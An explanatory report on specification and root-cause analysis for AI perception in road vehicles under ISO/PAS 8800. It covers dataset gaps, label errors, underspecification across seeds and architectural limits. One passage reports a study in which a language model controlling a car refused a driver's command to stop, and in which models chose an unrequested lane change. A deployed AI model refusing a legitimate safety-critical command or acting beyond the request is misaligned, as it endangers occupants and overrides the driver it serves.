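When a requirement doesn't specify how to label something, the people who label the training images have to decide. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) attributes many inaccurate labels to subjective judgement or vague instructions, and disagreement between annotators mainly to ambiguity. It proposes written annotation requirements with measurable limits and explicit exceptions. Without them, one annotator may label a person on a scooter as a pedestrian while another does not, and the network learns from inconsistent labels.

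The training objective is less visible. During training, a program adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the labels. The developers may have a good written requirement about nearby pedestrians, but it has no effect on the weights unless they build it into the loss or the data. Suppose the loss in effect counts every missed pedestrian equally, and training could produce either of these networks:

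| | Miss rate within 30 metres (10% of pedestrians) | Miss rate beyond 30 metres (90%) | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 2% | 4% | 3.8% |
| Network B | 5% | 3% | 3.2% |

Network B has the lower average, so training favours it, although it misses two and a half times as many of the people the car is about to reach.

Burton lists a related problem, the lack of scalable oversight, as a cause of insufficiencies in a model. This problem occurs when checking what people really want takes too many resources to repeat for every training example, so developers train on a less demanding substitute.

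### Training data as a specification

Developers cannot specify the correct output for every possible image, so they train the network with labelled examples. Burton describes this as using training data "in place of a detailed specification". Burton and Herd call the chosen datasets an "implicit specification" and treat inadequate data as a form of specification insufficiency under ISO 21448.

If the training data are the specification, many apparent performance insufficiencies are insufficiencies of specification. For example, if the network misses the man in the dark raincoat because the training images contained no raincoats, the specification is incomplete, even though the written requirements may be adequate. The only remaining performance insufficiencies would be those that better data couldn't prevent, such as a network too small for its task or a camera with too little resolution.

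Labelling mistakes show why it can't be entirely right to treat the dataset as the specification. Suppose an annotator labels some small children as bollards and the network learns to do the same. If the dataset were the specification, the network would be correct, but everyone would call it wrong because they know what the labels should have been, even if nobody wrote it down. The dataset is better understood as a fallible attempt to convey the intended behaviour. Burton and Herd seem to accept this in practice, since they expect developers to write down the properties a dataset should have and trace them to the safety requirements.

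### The missing animal

UL's *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the training set in the missing animal example incomplete "due to insufficient specification". But the same accident could happen if the specification were good and the data team failed to follow it.

UL doesn't name the animal, so suppose it is a wild boar. If a dataset that met every written requirement would have contained boar, the specification was adequate and the fault lies in how the team collected the data. Otherwise, the specification had a gap. An investigator can't tell which explanation is right from the network and the images alone and needs the project's documents.

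| What the documents and data show | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| The definition of the input space lists deer, dogs and horses but no boar | Insufficiency of specification |
| The dataset requirements call for 2,000 images of boar, and the dataset has none | Performance insufficiency caused by a gap in the data |
| The requirements say only "animals", and the team collected deer and dogs | Insufficiency of specification, because the requirement is vague |
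| The dataset has the 2,000 images, and the network still misses boar | Performance insufficiency, unless 2,000 was too few to ask for |

A developer who follows ISO/PAS 8800 should have most of these documents. *Output Type Before Quality* (2026), which derives criteria for explanation methods from automotive safety standards, finds provisions in clause 11 on the completeness and representativeness of datasets, and on tracing datasets to their requirements. ISO's published table of contents also lists separate subclauses for dataset verification and validation. In ordinary engineering usage, verification checks whether a product meets its requirements, and validation checks whether the requirements were the right ones. If ISO uses the words this way, verification should reveal that a dataset lacks boar its requirements mention, but only validation could reveal that the requirements omit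 boar.

UL describes the data gap and the specification gap as parts of one causal chain, so an investigator who examines only the dataset would miss part of the cause. UL can assert this connection because its case is hypothetical. A real investigation would need separate evidence that the specification gap contributed.

The answer also depends on how broad the requirement is. For pedestrian detection, Burton and Herd suggest a simpler requirement to detect all obstacles, human or not. This would cover the boar, so the failure to detect it could no longer be attributed to a missing requirement on the AI system. But the data team couldn't tell from "all obstacles" which images to collect. The AI system's specification could then be complete while the dataset's is not, and an investigator would have to say which of the two is insufficient.

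The classification of an error can also change over time. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving AI safety requirements partly from the definition of the input space and partly from functional insufficiencies found during operation. After the first collision with a boar, the requirements should therefore include boar. If the next dataset still contains none, the problem is now in the data rather than the specification.

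### Underspecification in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers use the similar word "underspecified" with a different meaning. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training set but is kept back for testing. In the same way, many solutions fit a system of equations that has more unknowns than equations.

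More formally, training chooses a model f that keeps the expected loss on the training distribution P low:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here X is an input, Y its correct label and ℓ the loss. Many models may come close to the minimum. A test on further data from P can't distinguish them, even if they behave very differently on data from other distributions.

D'Amour and colleagues showed this in the original experiment by training 50 copies of the same image classifier, ResNet-50, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, an arbitrary number that determines details such as the starting weights. They then tested all 50 networks on ordinary images, artificially corrupted images, and ObjectNet, a collection of images of familiar objects in unusual settings.

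| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet images | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The networks' accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A network's accuracy on ordinary images was also a weak predictor of its accuracy on corrupted ones. Even networks with similar average accuracy could disagree on many individual images. On average, pairs of networks gave different answers for 16% of ordinary images and 51% of ObjectNet images.

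A larger model with far more pre-training data was more accurate, but its results still depended on the seed. The results of ten models that detect eye disease in retinal photographs also depended on the seed. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. A carmaker that changes its camera supplier could run into the same problem.

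Newer studies have found the effect in other measurements. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examined certified robustness, which requires a mathematical proof that small changes to an input don't alter the result. For networks that read handwritten digits, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.057 points for accuracy and 20.5 to 28.9 points for certified robustness. According to the paper, picking the best seed afterwards is a poor remedy because it amounts to tuning the model on the data used for its final evaluation and gives little confidence that the model has learned the underlying structure.

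*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that ambiguity, roughly the share of test cases on which models of similar accuracy don't all agree, reached about 50%. Larger sets of such models didn't always have more ambiguity, so counting the models isn't enough to estimate it. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) used simulations to show that variation between random seeds increases the evidence needed to claim that one model beats another. The paper describes this work as preliminary.

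Underspecification and an insufficiency of specification can occur separately. A written specification may fully cover pixelated images, yet training may still produce some networks that handle them and some that don't. The networks that fail have a performance insufficiency, and testers can reject them because the requirement exists. If the specification omits wild boar that the system needs to detect, it has a gap even if all 50 networks behave identically. The two concepts are the same only if one treats the data as the specification, because the data then don't determine which model to build. It seems better to keep them separate, since improving a written requirement has no effect on a network until someone trains or tests against it.

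D'Amour and colleagues also contrast underspecification with what they call structural failure, in which a model scores better on the data by learning the wrong pattern. In one case, a network for diagnosing skin lesions improved its score by relying on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the suspicious lesions before photographing them. This is close to having a wrong objective, and every retrained copy would probably have the same defect.

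Retraining can therefore provide some evidence about the cause of an error. If engineers train the raincoat detector 20 times and all 20 networks miss the man, something in the data or the objective probably leads to the mistake. If only six miss him, whether a network makes the mistake depends on chance in training. But this test can't distinguish a data gap from underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues attribute underspecification to training data with too little information to separate the right pattern from a spurious one, and a lack of raincoats may be such a shortage. Engineers still need the project's documents to find out whether anyone asked for raincoats.

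Recent research on language models uses "underspecification" in a sense much closer to that of safety standards. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) applies the term to requirements that a user leaves out of a prompt. Tests with 60 requirements across three tasks showed that models often guess the missing ones, but inconsistently, and that these guesses are more likely to get worse when the developer updates the model. Putting every requirement into one prompt made performance worse because the models had trouble following long instructions.

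*AM-Bench* (2026) tested agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks. When the goal was unclear or missing, the completion rate fell by 57.2 percentage points. When the constraints were unclear or missing, it fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0 points. A missing constraint is therefore easy to overlook, because the completion rate barely changes. Similarly, the car that drives past the police officer would pass a test that only counts completed journeys.

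### Complexity as the source of the gaps

Burton and Herd try to explain why specifications have gaps through the "semantic gap", the difference between what people intend and what they have specified. It arises when the intentions are more varied than the written text. They identify three sources of this gap. The first is a complex and unpredictable environment. The second is the complexity of the system itself and of its interactions with people and other machines. The third is the transfer of decisions from a person to a system without the person's understanding of context. For example, a driver who sees a ball roll into the road expects a child to follow, even without a written rule.

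In their account, complexity leads to uncertainty (a lack of knowledge), which leads to insufficiencies. In specifications, they find this uncertainty in both parts of the safety contract, the assumptions and the guarantees. Engineers can't be sure that the assumptions describe all relevant inputs, or that the guarantees, once translated into measurable properties such as robustness to sensor noise, are enough to keep the car safe. The assumptions can also become outdated, for instance when e-scooters first appear in a city.

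Another problem with the guarantees is that engineers should choose which properties to measure by considering how the model is likely to fail, but some failures appear only in testing or on the road. The specification therefore can't be complete before the model exists. This differs substantially from the usual picture, in which engineers finish the requirements and then build something to meet them.

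Burton and Herd grade uncertainty on a four-level scale by the economist Sheila Dow. At the lower levels, engineers can express uncertainty as a variance or a confidence interval, and more test images help reduce it. At the higher levels, the evidence may be incomplete, or nobody may know enough about the structure of the problem to calculate a probability. Burton and Herd place the question of what constitutes a pedestrian at the top level, where the uncertainty is potentially severe and may amount to ignorance. More images of the kinds of pedestrian the engineers already have in mind would narrow the confidence interval but would not reveal a kind they had overlooked. Burton and Herd therefore think that, during development, engineers may be able to argue only qualitatively that a specification has no gaps. Quantitative evidence such as accident rates comes later, when the system is in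 operation.

Two teams might both leave wild boar out of their specifications. One is building a car for all of Europe and misses the boar despite consulting zoologists and listing 40 species. The other is building a shuttle for a single forest road with boar warning signs along it. The label "insufficiency of specification" fits both omissions, but complexity explains only the first well. The second team was careless, and an ordinary review would have helped it more than a theory of uncertainty.

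The account therefore seems more useful for predicting where gaps will remain after careful work than for diagnosing a particular accident. It would predict few gaps for a model that estimates battery charge and many for a pedestrian detector in a city. Unlike the label alone, it also suggests remedies, such as restricting the ODD or simplifying the task. So far, though, its predictions are only a rough ranking. *Complexity, uncertainty and the Safety of ML* proposes treating the complexity of the task, the data and the model as continuous scales, while Burton and Herd leave better definitions of task and environmental complexity to future research.

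Burton and Herd concluded that a convincing safety argument may be possible if engineers understand either the environment and task or the system's behaviour well. If engineers understand neither, Burton and Herd considered such an argument inconceivable with the methods of 2023.

### Value alignment

The term "value alignment" in ISO/PAS 8800 seems well suited to describing wrong objectives. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) quotes the ISO/PAS 8800 definition, which says that the behaviour of the AI system "is aligned with human values and with the expected human intent". The part about intent would cover Network B, which training optimised for something other than what its developers meant.

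Feakins and colleagues count only a few short sections on the subject in ISO/PAS 8800 and call the coverage sparse. In ISO's August 2024 draft, a section called "Alignment of intention" takes up less than a page of an informative annex on architectural and development measures. Feakins and colleagues find five methods in the published text: adversarial testing, an ethical framework, value specification, reward modelling and robustness testing. For a large language model, value specification often means telling the model in plain text how to behave, which they regard as untested in safety-critical use. Reward modelling, which trains a model on judgements about its outputs, is expensive, and usually only the model's original developer can do it.

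They examined these problems with Talk2Drive, an open-source system that takes spoken commands from a driver. One program transcribes the speech, and a language model then selects a script that controls the car. They tried 30 commands with each of four language models, all since replaced by newer ones. When the driver asked the car to stop, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused, while the other three models selected the stop script.

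The models' choices agreed with a simple keyword rule in 57% to 70% of cases, but Feakins and colleagues warn that agreement doesn't mean correctness. When the driver asked to speed up, all four models and the rule selected a lane change to the left. The driver hadn't asked for a lane change, though it may sometimes be a sensible way to go faster. The experiment shows that such failures can happen, but 30 commands per model are too few to show how often. Feakins and colleagues conclude that the methods in ISO/PAS 8800 are incomplete for language models that control vehicles. This seems fair, since the companies that made these models didn't build them for cars.

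Whether a wrong objective is an insufficiency of specification depends on whose objective it is. The term fits well if a carmaker trains its own detector with a loss function that counts near and distant pedestrians equally, because that function is a derived requirement in mathematical form. ISO 21448 applies the term to derived requirements too.

The refusal to stop is harder to classify. The carmaker may have specified clearly that the car must stop on command, but another company trained the model for general use and presumably had good reasons to make it refuse some requests. From the carmaker's point of view, the requirement was right and the component didn't meet it, which is a performance insufficiency. One could also argue that the carmaker should have required a model that never refuses a safety-critical command, which would make this an insufficiency of specification. A single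 refusal isn't enough to show that the training objective caused it. Feakins and colleagues treat it as over-refusal, a known tendency of language models to decline harmless requests, but they had no access to GPT-3.5 Turbo's training details.

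## Training data and model architecture as root causes

Even when every requirement is adequate, a network can fail to detect a man in a dark raincoat because of defects in its training images or because its architecture is inadequate for the task. If the training images include no raincoats, a larger network may not help, and adding images does little when the network is too small.

A wrong output seldom reveals its cause. In a small experiment in *Output Type Before Quality*, NVIDIA researchers disturbed 1,996 clips of real driving in seven ways, including darkness, fog and motion blur, and tried to learn to identify the disturbance from the driving model's downstream signals. The diagnosis was right about 30% of the time, no better than always giving the most common answer (30.8%). A gap in the training set is a less direct cause of error than a disturbed image, so it is probably even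 harder to infer from the output.

### Defects in the training data

A case is missing when the training set has no examples of something in the input space, such as the animal in UL's example. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) mentions a dataset without night scenes for a car meant to drive at night. Training reduces the loss only on the images it uses, so it doesn't correct the network's response to a missing case. That response then depends on what the new object resembles. The network may respond to a man in a raincoat as it would to a man in a long coat, or as it would to a hedge.

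In an imbalanced training set, some cases are present but rare. *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* (Kassem Sbeyti, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports up to a 260-fold difference between the most and least frequent classes in its driving data. Suppose a training set has 26,000 cars and 100 motorcycles, and the loss counts every object equally. Reducing the loss by 0.01 per car then lowers the total as much as reducing it by 2.6 per motorcycle. Training may therefore produce a network that is slightly better at detecting cars but much worse at detecting motorcycles.

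Wrong labels come in three kinds: an object without a box around it, a badly placed box, and a box with the wrong class. A missing label is different from a missing case. The image does show the pedestrian, but the training program treats her as background and penalises the network for detecting her. Suppose annotators overlooked a share q of a group of pedestrians who all look alike to the network. The network gives every member of this group the same confidence p, and the usual loss for such a yes-or-no decision averages

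L(p) = −(1 − q) log p − q log(1 − p)

This is lowest when p = 1 − q. If annotators overlooked 40% of the group, the best confidence is 0.6. With a detection threshold of 0.7, the detector misses all of these pedestrians, including those the annotators labeled.

The other two kinds of label error have more limited effects. Badly placed boxes teach the network to place its own boxes badly, which matters if the car uses the lower edge of the box to estimate a pedestrian's distance. Wrong class labels matter when later software treats the classes differently.

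A dataset can also be accurate and varied but come from the wrong sensors or places. Suppose developers record all their images from vans with a camera 2.6 metres above the road, then install the network in a car with its camera at 1.3 metres. On a flat road, the distance in the image between the horizon and a pedestrian's feet is proportional to the camera's height divided by the pedestrian's distance. The feet of a pedestrian 40 metres from the car therefore appear as far below the horizon as those of a pedestrian 80 metres from the van. A network that had learned to judge distance from this cue would estimate 80 metres instead of 40.

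Leakage occurs when information from the test set gets into training. Abbaspour and colleagues explain that this can happen when developers put consecutive video frames into different sets or record both sets on the same streets. They describe an analysis by Lilja and colleagues of two public driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, whose training and test sets often revisit the same locations. When Lilja and colleagues separated the sets geographically, mapping networks performed significantly worse.

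Unlike the other defects, leakage mainly hides errors. If 40% of the test images are near-copies of training images and the network gets 99% of those right but only 90% of the others, the measured accuracy is 93.6%. The network itself is no worse, but its developers may release it too early. Leakage can also worsen outputs indirectly if developers compare several networks and choose the one that has memorised the most. It therefore seems more accurate to call leakage a cause of undetected insufficiencies than a cause of AI errors, although both readings are defensible.

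### Experiments with driving data

Label errors are common even in datasets that researchers have used for years. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four public datasets, including the street-scene datasets KITTI and Cityscapes. Annotators marked every object they could find, then drew a box around each one. At least 11 people classified each object. The number of labelled objects rose from 39,597 to 63,348 in KITTI and from 62,649 to 65,856 in Cityscapes.

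The errors they found vary greatly depending on which objects are counted. In the table, "large, clear objects" are at least 40 pixels high and have a class probability of at least 0.8, based on the annotators' answers. The percentages are relative to the number of original labels.

| Label error | KITTI, all objects | KITTI, large, clear objects | Cityscapes, all objects | Cityscapes, large, clear objects |
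|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing box | 57.4% | 2.4% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| Badly placed box | 18.1% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| Wrong class | 2.6% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Penquitt and colleagues conclude that missing labels are the main problem in all four datasets. That holds for the full count, but among large, clear objects in KITTI, badly placed boxes are more than twice as common as missing ones. Objects that are large in the image tend to be close to the car, so badly placed boxes may matter more for safety than the totals suggest. The KITTI figure for missing boxes also includes objects in regions that the original annotators marked as "don't care". A training program can ignore these regions and not penalise the network for what it detects there.

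Better labels changed the detectors' measured performance considerably but left their ranking largely the same. A carmaker that tests on flawed labels may therefore choose the right detector but misjudge how often it fails.

*Impact of Localization Errors on Label Quality for Online HD Map Construction* (Blumberg, Merkert and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of label errors on a network by changing the labels and keeping everything else the same. The network draws a map of lane markings, road edges and pedestrian crossings from a car's sensor data. Carmakers could get cheap training labels for this task by matching data from customers' cars with an existing map. But if a car's estimate of its own position is wrong, the map labels don't line up with what its sensors recorded.

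Blumberg and colleagues simulated such position errors in the training labels of Argoverse 2 and left the test labels unchanged. They split the training and test data geographically to avoid leakage. The scores below are mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects both missed and false elements.

| Position error in the training labels | Share of labels affected | mAP |
|---|---|---|
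| None | 0% | 45.8 |
| Gradual drift of up to 2 m and 1° | 50% | 43.1 |
| Gradual drift of up to 2 m and 1° | 100% | 38.9 |
| Random jitter of up to 2 m, mostly under 1 m | 100% | 42.1 |
| Smooth wavering of up to 1 m | 100% | 37.8 |
| Smooth wavering of up to 2 m | 100% | 27.0 |

In the worst case, label errors alone cut the network's score by about 40%. Heading errors also matter, especially for distant labels. An error of 1° moves a label 30 metres away by about half a metre, but a label 5 metres away by only 9 centimetres.

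Blumberg and colleagues also conclude that performance falls more than proportionally as the share of distorted labels grows, but the evidence for this is weaker. With drift, distorting the first half of the labels lowered the score by 2.7 points and distorting the second half lowered it by 4.2, a difference of 1.5 points. However, in the jitter experiments, adding a small heading error raised the score by 1.2 points, which is hard to explain except by chance. Differences of about a point may therefore be due to chance, whereas the fall from 45.8 to 27.0 is far too large to be explained that way.

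Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues tested class imbalance by training a small detector, EfficientDet-D0, on 598 labelled KITTI images. Its average precision for sitting people, the rarest class, was 22.9. They then cut rare objects out of the same images, enlarged them and pasted them side by side into 18 extra training images. The score for sitting people rose to 27.8 with the same network and no new people in the dataset. Scores for the common classes fell by about a point at most.

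The same approach did not help with a class that was almost absent from the data. In their sample of BDD100K, a larger American driving dataset, the "train" class had a single example, partly hidden behind something else. The detector scored zero on trains whichever balancing method they used. Showing the detector the same example more often adds no information about what other trains look like.

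In another experiment, a trained detector labelled more than 5,000 further KITTI images, and a second detector learned from these automatic labels and the original ones. The second detector scored 48.5, which rose to 52.2 after the researchers removed the badly fitting boxes from the automatic labels. Removing every image in which the first detector had missed an object lowered the score to 47.5, because fewer than half the images remained. Keeping images with some missing labels was therefore better than discarding them, but the missing labels may still have lowered the score.

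Earlier studies disagree about the effect of missing labels. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues report that one study found that detectors get significantly worse as more labels are missing, while two others found them robust. Their own results show that the effect depends on the class of the missing objects. The formula for p suggests another explanation. Missing labels lower the network's confidence gradually, but a detection is lost only when the confidence falls below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the network still detects a group if annotators overlook 20% of it, because the confidence is 0.8, but it misses the whole group if they overlook 60%.

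### Limits of the architecture

Class imbalance doesn't explain some of the scores on BDD100K. Traffic lights were the third most common of the nine classes with reported results, yet the detector scored only 7.8 on them, compared with 24.7 on buses, which were rarer. Traffic lights are small, and the detector received images of only 1024 by 512 pixels, so a lack of detail is a likely cause of the low score. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues didn't test this, and noisy labels could also be responsible.

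Detail disappears quickly as an image is processed. A camera that is 1,920 pixels wide with a 60° field of view shows a 1.75-metre pedestrian at 80 metres as a figure about 36 pixels tall and 10 wide. If pre-processing halves the image to save computing time, the figure is 18 by 5 pixels. Many detectors then summarise the image in cells of, for example, 8 by 8 pixels. The pedestrian is then about two cells high and less than one cell wide, and most of each cell shows the background.

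In this example, the camera worked correctly, but the AI system's design discarded information the camera had captured. Engineers who look only inside the trained network could overlook the resizing, because it is a pre-processing step.

A network's capacity, which depends on its number of weights and layers, also limits how complicated a relationship it can represent. Telling a dark figure from a tree trunk may require several fine distinctions. A small network has to use the same weights for many purposes, and training adjusts them in whatever way reduces the loss most. Such a network also makes mistakes on the images it trained on, which helps identify low capacity as the cause.

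Sometimes the type of model is unsuitable, whatever its size. A network that processes one frame at a time can recognise a child at the kerb but cannot detect whether she is moving. Training it on more single frames would not change that, because the information about movement is in the difference between frames. Another example is a detector that discards one of two bounding boxes when they overlap by more than half, to avoid reporting the same person twice. If a child stands in front of her father, the detector may report only one person.

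Training settings can limit the performance of a well-designed network. The learning rate determines how much each step changes the weights. If it is too high, the weights keep overshooting good values. If it is too low, or if training ends too early, the network performs well below what it could achieve. If training goes on too long, the network may memorise its training images instead of learning what they have in common.

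Abbaspour and colleagues add that training relies on heuristics and may end in a local optimum, where no small change to the weights helps although a very different set would be better. They list this problem twice in their table of challenges, attributing it once to heuristic training and once to too few examples.

**Uncalibrated confidence.** If a network's confidence doesn't match how often it is right, it can cause harm even when the class it ranks highest is reasonable, because other parts of the car use that confidence. Suppose a camera network gives a 1% probability that a pedestrian is ahead and a radar gives 80%. If the two sources are independent and a pedestrian was as likely as not beforehand, the combined odds are

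(0.01 / 0.99) × (0.80 / 0.20) ≈ 0.04

which is a probability of about 4%, and the car drives on. If the camera network had given a more realistic 30%, the same calculation would yield 63%, and the car could brake. In both cases the camera network considers it more likely that nobody is there, but only the overconfident one overrules the radar.

A network's overconfidence may come from its design, its training settings or the labels in its training data. If seven of 11 annotators see a pedestrian and four cannot tell, an ordinary dataset records only "pedestrian". Training then pushes the network's confidence towards 100%, although only 64% of the annotators saw a pedestrian. Penquitt and colleagues therefore recorded the whole distribution of answers. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) classes miscalibration as a model failure and label noise as a data problem, but adds that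 such causes contribute to failures at more than one level.

### Accuracy lost in compression

The network in a car often differs slightly from the one developers trained. A vehicle's processor has limited memory and power, so developers compress the network. They may remove weights that seem unimportant, train a smaller network to imitate the large one, or store the weights with less precision.

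The last method, quantisation, typically replaces 32-bit numbers with 8-bit ones, which can take only 256 values. If a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1, neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart, and rounding changes each weight by at most 0.004. But if one unusual weight is 8 and the whole layer uses a single scale, the values have to cover −8 to 8 and are about 0.063 apart. Every weight smaller than about 0.03 in size then becomes zero, and the layer loses many of the small differences between its weights. Engineers can reduce this loss by using separate scales for different parts of the layer.

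Average accuracy can hide the accuracy a network loses on less common cases when it is compressed. Suppose a test set contains 950 pedestrians in good light and 50 in dark clothes at dusk. The original network misses 10 in each group. The compressed network misses 10 in good light and 15 at dusk. The overall miss rate rises only from 2% to 2.5%, but the miss rate at dusk rises from 20% to 30%.

Compression is the easiest of these causes to diagnose, because engineers still have the original network and can run both versions on the same image. Compression is the cause if only the compressed network misses the man in the raincoat, but not if both do. ISO's August 2024 draft at least groups the remedies for compression with those for architecture. Its annex on architectural and development measures has headings for optimising parameters for the target hardware, for training one network to imitate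 another, and for an "analysis for differences".

### Telling data from architecture

For most other errors no such comparison exists, so engineers have to create one by changing one possible cause while keeping the other constant. According to *Output Type Before Quality*, clause 13 of ISO/PAS 8800 requires the safety analysis to identify AI errors, faults and functional insufficiencies. The paper interprets the causal evidence needed for this as evidence of what happens when someone changes one variable (an intervention), but says other readings are possible.

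For data and architecture, the intervention can work like this:

1. Collect test images that contain the kind of case the network gets wrong, such as 5,000 pedestrians in dark clothing at dusk. Check their labels and keep them out of training.
2. Measure the network's miss rate for such pedestrians in the training images and in the test images.
3. Train the same network again on a half and a quarter of the training images.
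4. Train a network half the size and one twice the size on all the images.
5. Repeat each run with several random seeds, to see how much the results vary by chance.

The table shows invented results for two detectors. Both miss 9% of the test pedestrians, so an ordinary test wouldn't distinguish them.

| Training run | Detector C: training / test miss rate | Detector D: training / test miss rate |
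|---|---|---|
| Same network, 25,000 images | 1.0% / 16.0% | 6.0% / 10.0% |
| Same network, 50,000 images | 1.3% / 12.0% | 7.2% / 9.4% |
| Same network, 100,000 images | 1.5% / 9.0% | 8.0% / 9.0% |
| Half the size, 100,000 images | 2.5% / 9.6% | 11.0% / 11.8% |
| Twice the size, 100,000 images | 0.8% / 8.9% | 4.5% / 6.0% |

Detector C's results suggest that its errors come from too little training data. It detects nearly all the pedestrians it trained on, so it has enough capacity for them, but it hasn't trained on enough examples to detect new ones reliably. Each doubling of the data reduces its test error by a quarter, while doubling the network's size makes almost no difference. If the trend continued, reaching a miss rate of 3% would take about 14 times as many images with the same mix. Collecting more images of pedestrians at dusk would probably cost much less.

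Detector D's results suggest that its architecture is the root cause. It misses 8% even of the pedestrians in its training data. Its training error rises with more data because a small network can fit a few images more closely than many. Its miss rate on the test data is levelling off, with the last two doublings of the training data reducing it by 0.6 and then 0.4 points. If each further doubling brought two-thirds of the previous improvement, the test miss rate would never fall below about 8.2%. Doubling the network's size reduces it to 6.0%.

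With 5,000 test pedestrians, a miss rate of 9% has a 95% margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points. Detector D's 3-point improvement from a larger network is clear, but Detector C's 0.1-point improvement is too small to distinguish from no change.

Results often don't isolate a single cause. If enlarging the network and adding training data each help a little, the network may be too small for the task and the dataset too small for a larger network. Engineers then have to try combinations of the two changes, and they may find that both limits contribute to the errors.

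A high training error can come from contradictory labels or a bad learning rate as well as from the architecture. If two annotators label the same kind of scene differently, no network can match both. A larger network may memorise the individual labelling mistakes, which lowers its training error but not its test error. Engineers should therefore check a sample of labels and try several training settings for each network size before attributing the error to the network's size.

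Wrong labels in the test set also limit measured performance. If 5% of the objects labelled as pedestrians are actually bollards, a perfect detector appears to miss 5% of pedestrians. The curve levels off as it does for Detector D, even though the network may be working correctly.

The diagnostic's most dangerous failure is false reassurance. If neither the training set nor the test set contains raincoats, both errors can be low even if the model fails on them. The method can explain an error engineers already know about only if the test images contain the case in question.

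If neither more data nor a larger network helps, the image may not contain enough information. When the network misses a pedestrian, for example, engineers can show people the original image and the smaller version that the network receives. If people find the pedestrian only in the original, the resizing step is the likely cause. If they find the pedestrian in neither, the problem probably lies with the camera or the lighting. If they find the pedestrian in both, something else is wrong, perhaps the type of model or the training settings.

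The diagnostic identifies a change that removes the error, but more than one change may do so. Suppose the original network would detect the man if it were also trained on 500 photographs of raincoats, and a larger network that had already learned about clothing from millions of other pictures would detect him without them. The error then depended on both the lack of raincoat photographs and the choice of the smaller network. Calling one of them the root cause is partly a decision about which remedy the developers should have used. The definition of a fault by Avizienis and colleagues leaves room for the same judgement.

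Recording both causes therefore seems better than forcing every error into one class. The record should include the comparison that supports each cause, because a finding of "insufficient data" is little more than a guess without it.

### Where the training process belongs

Dividing root causes into data and architecture leaves out the software that trains the network, which includes the training code, the optimiser that adjusts the weights, and the framework on which both run. This software could be a separate class of root cause or part of the architecture class.

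Suppose a network performs too poorly because it was trained with a learning rate of 0.1, when 0.001 would have worked. An engineer may have chosen 0.1 after too few trials, chosen 0.001 but mistyped it, or entered 0.001 correctly and had it changed by a defect in the framework. The network could have the same weights and miss the same pedestrians in all three cases. Only the first case results from a design decision. The third requires a correction to the framework, which may have affected other projects too.

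Researchers divide the causes of AI errors in different ways. Burton's model traces insufficiencies to the training data or the architecture, but he also lists hyper-parameters (the settings of the model and its training) alongside architecture when he describes the scope of a machine-learning system. He thinks ordinary software safety methods apply to the training platform but are poorly suited to limitations in the trained model. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) makes a finer division, with separate layers for the AI model, the framework and the toolkit. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* also distinguishes failures that originate in data, models and tools.

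The public accounts of ISO/PAS 8800 cited here don't give the names or number of its root cause classes. The clause on these classes, 6.7.2, is at most two pages long. *Output Type Before Quality* cites it as implying a distinction between a root cause and a symptom. The software company Model Engineering Solutions gives "data gaps or AI model limitations" as examples of root causes under ISO/PAS 8800. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld attribute output insufficiencies to limitations in how a model "was trained or specified", as opposed to a software bug.

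Data is covered more visibly, in clause 11.4.3, "Dataset safety analysis", which takes up about six pages. *Output Type Before Quality* places material on dataset insufficiencies there. Abbaspour and colleagues list the properties that ISO expects of a dataset, including accuracy, completeness, independence and representativeness. Several of the defects described above are failures of these properties. Missing cases make a dataset incomplete, wrong labels make it inaccurate, and leakage violates independence. However, these are desirable properties rather than classes of root causes, and nothing public shows that 6.7.2 divides root causes in the same way.

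ISO/PAS 8800 addresses the training process in at least two places. Clause 15 covers confidence in AI development frameworks and software tools, and includes a page on principles for training and evaluating models. In the lifecycle diagram that Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld adapted from ISO, this clause runs alongside all the development stages. Hyperparameter tuning and confidence calibration appear in the 2024 draft's annex on architectural and development measures. The document seems to treat settings as part of model design, and tools as a separate concern. These headings are only indirect evidence about causes, because they organise the measures developers take rather than the reasons networks fail.

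The same division would still work well for causes. It makes sense to put training settings and architecture in one class because engineers choose them together, detect bad choices with similar experiments, and correct them without new data. A defect in the code or the framework is different because the program didn't do what its developers intended, and running the same experiment with a larger network may only reproduce the defect. It is a separate question whether such a defect, or a mistake in converting labels from one format to another, counts as a systematic fault.

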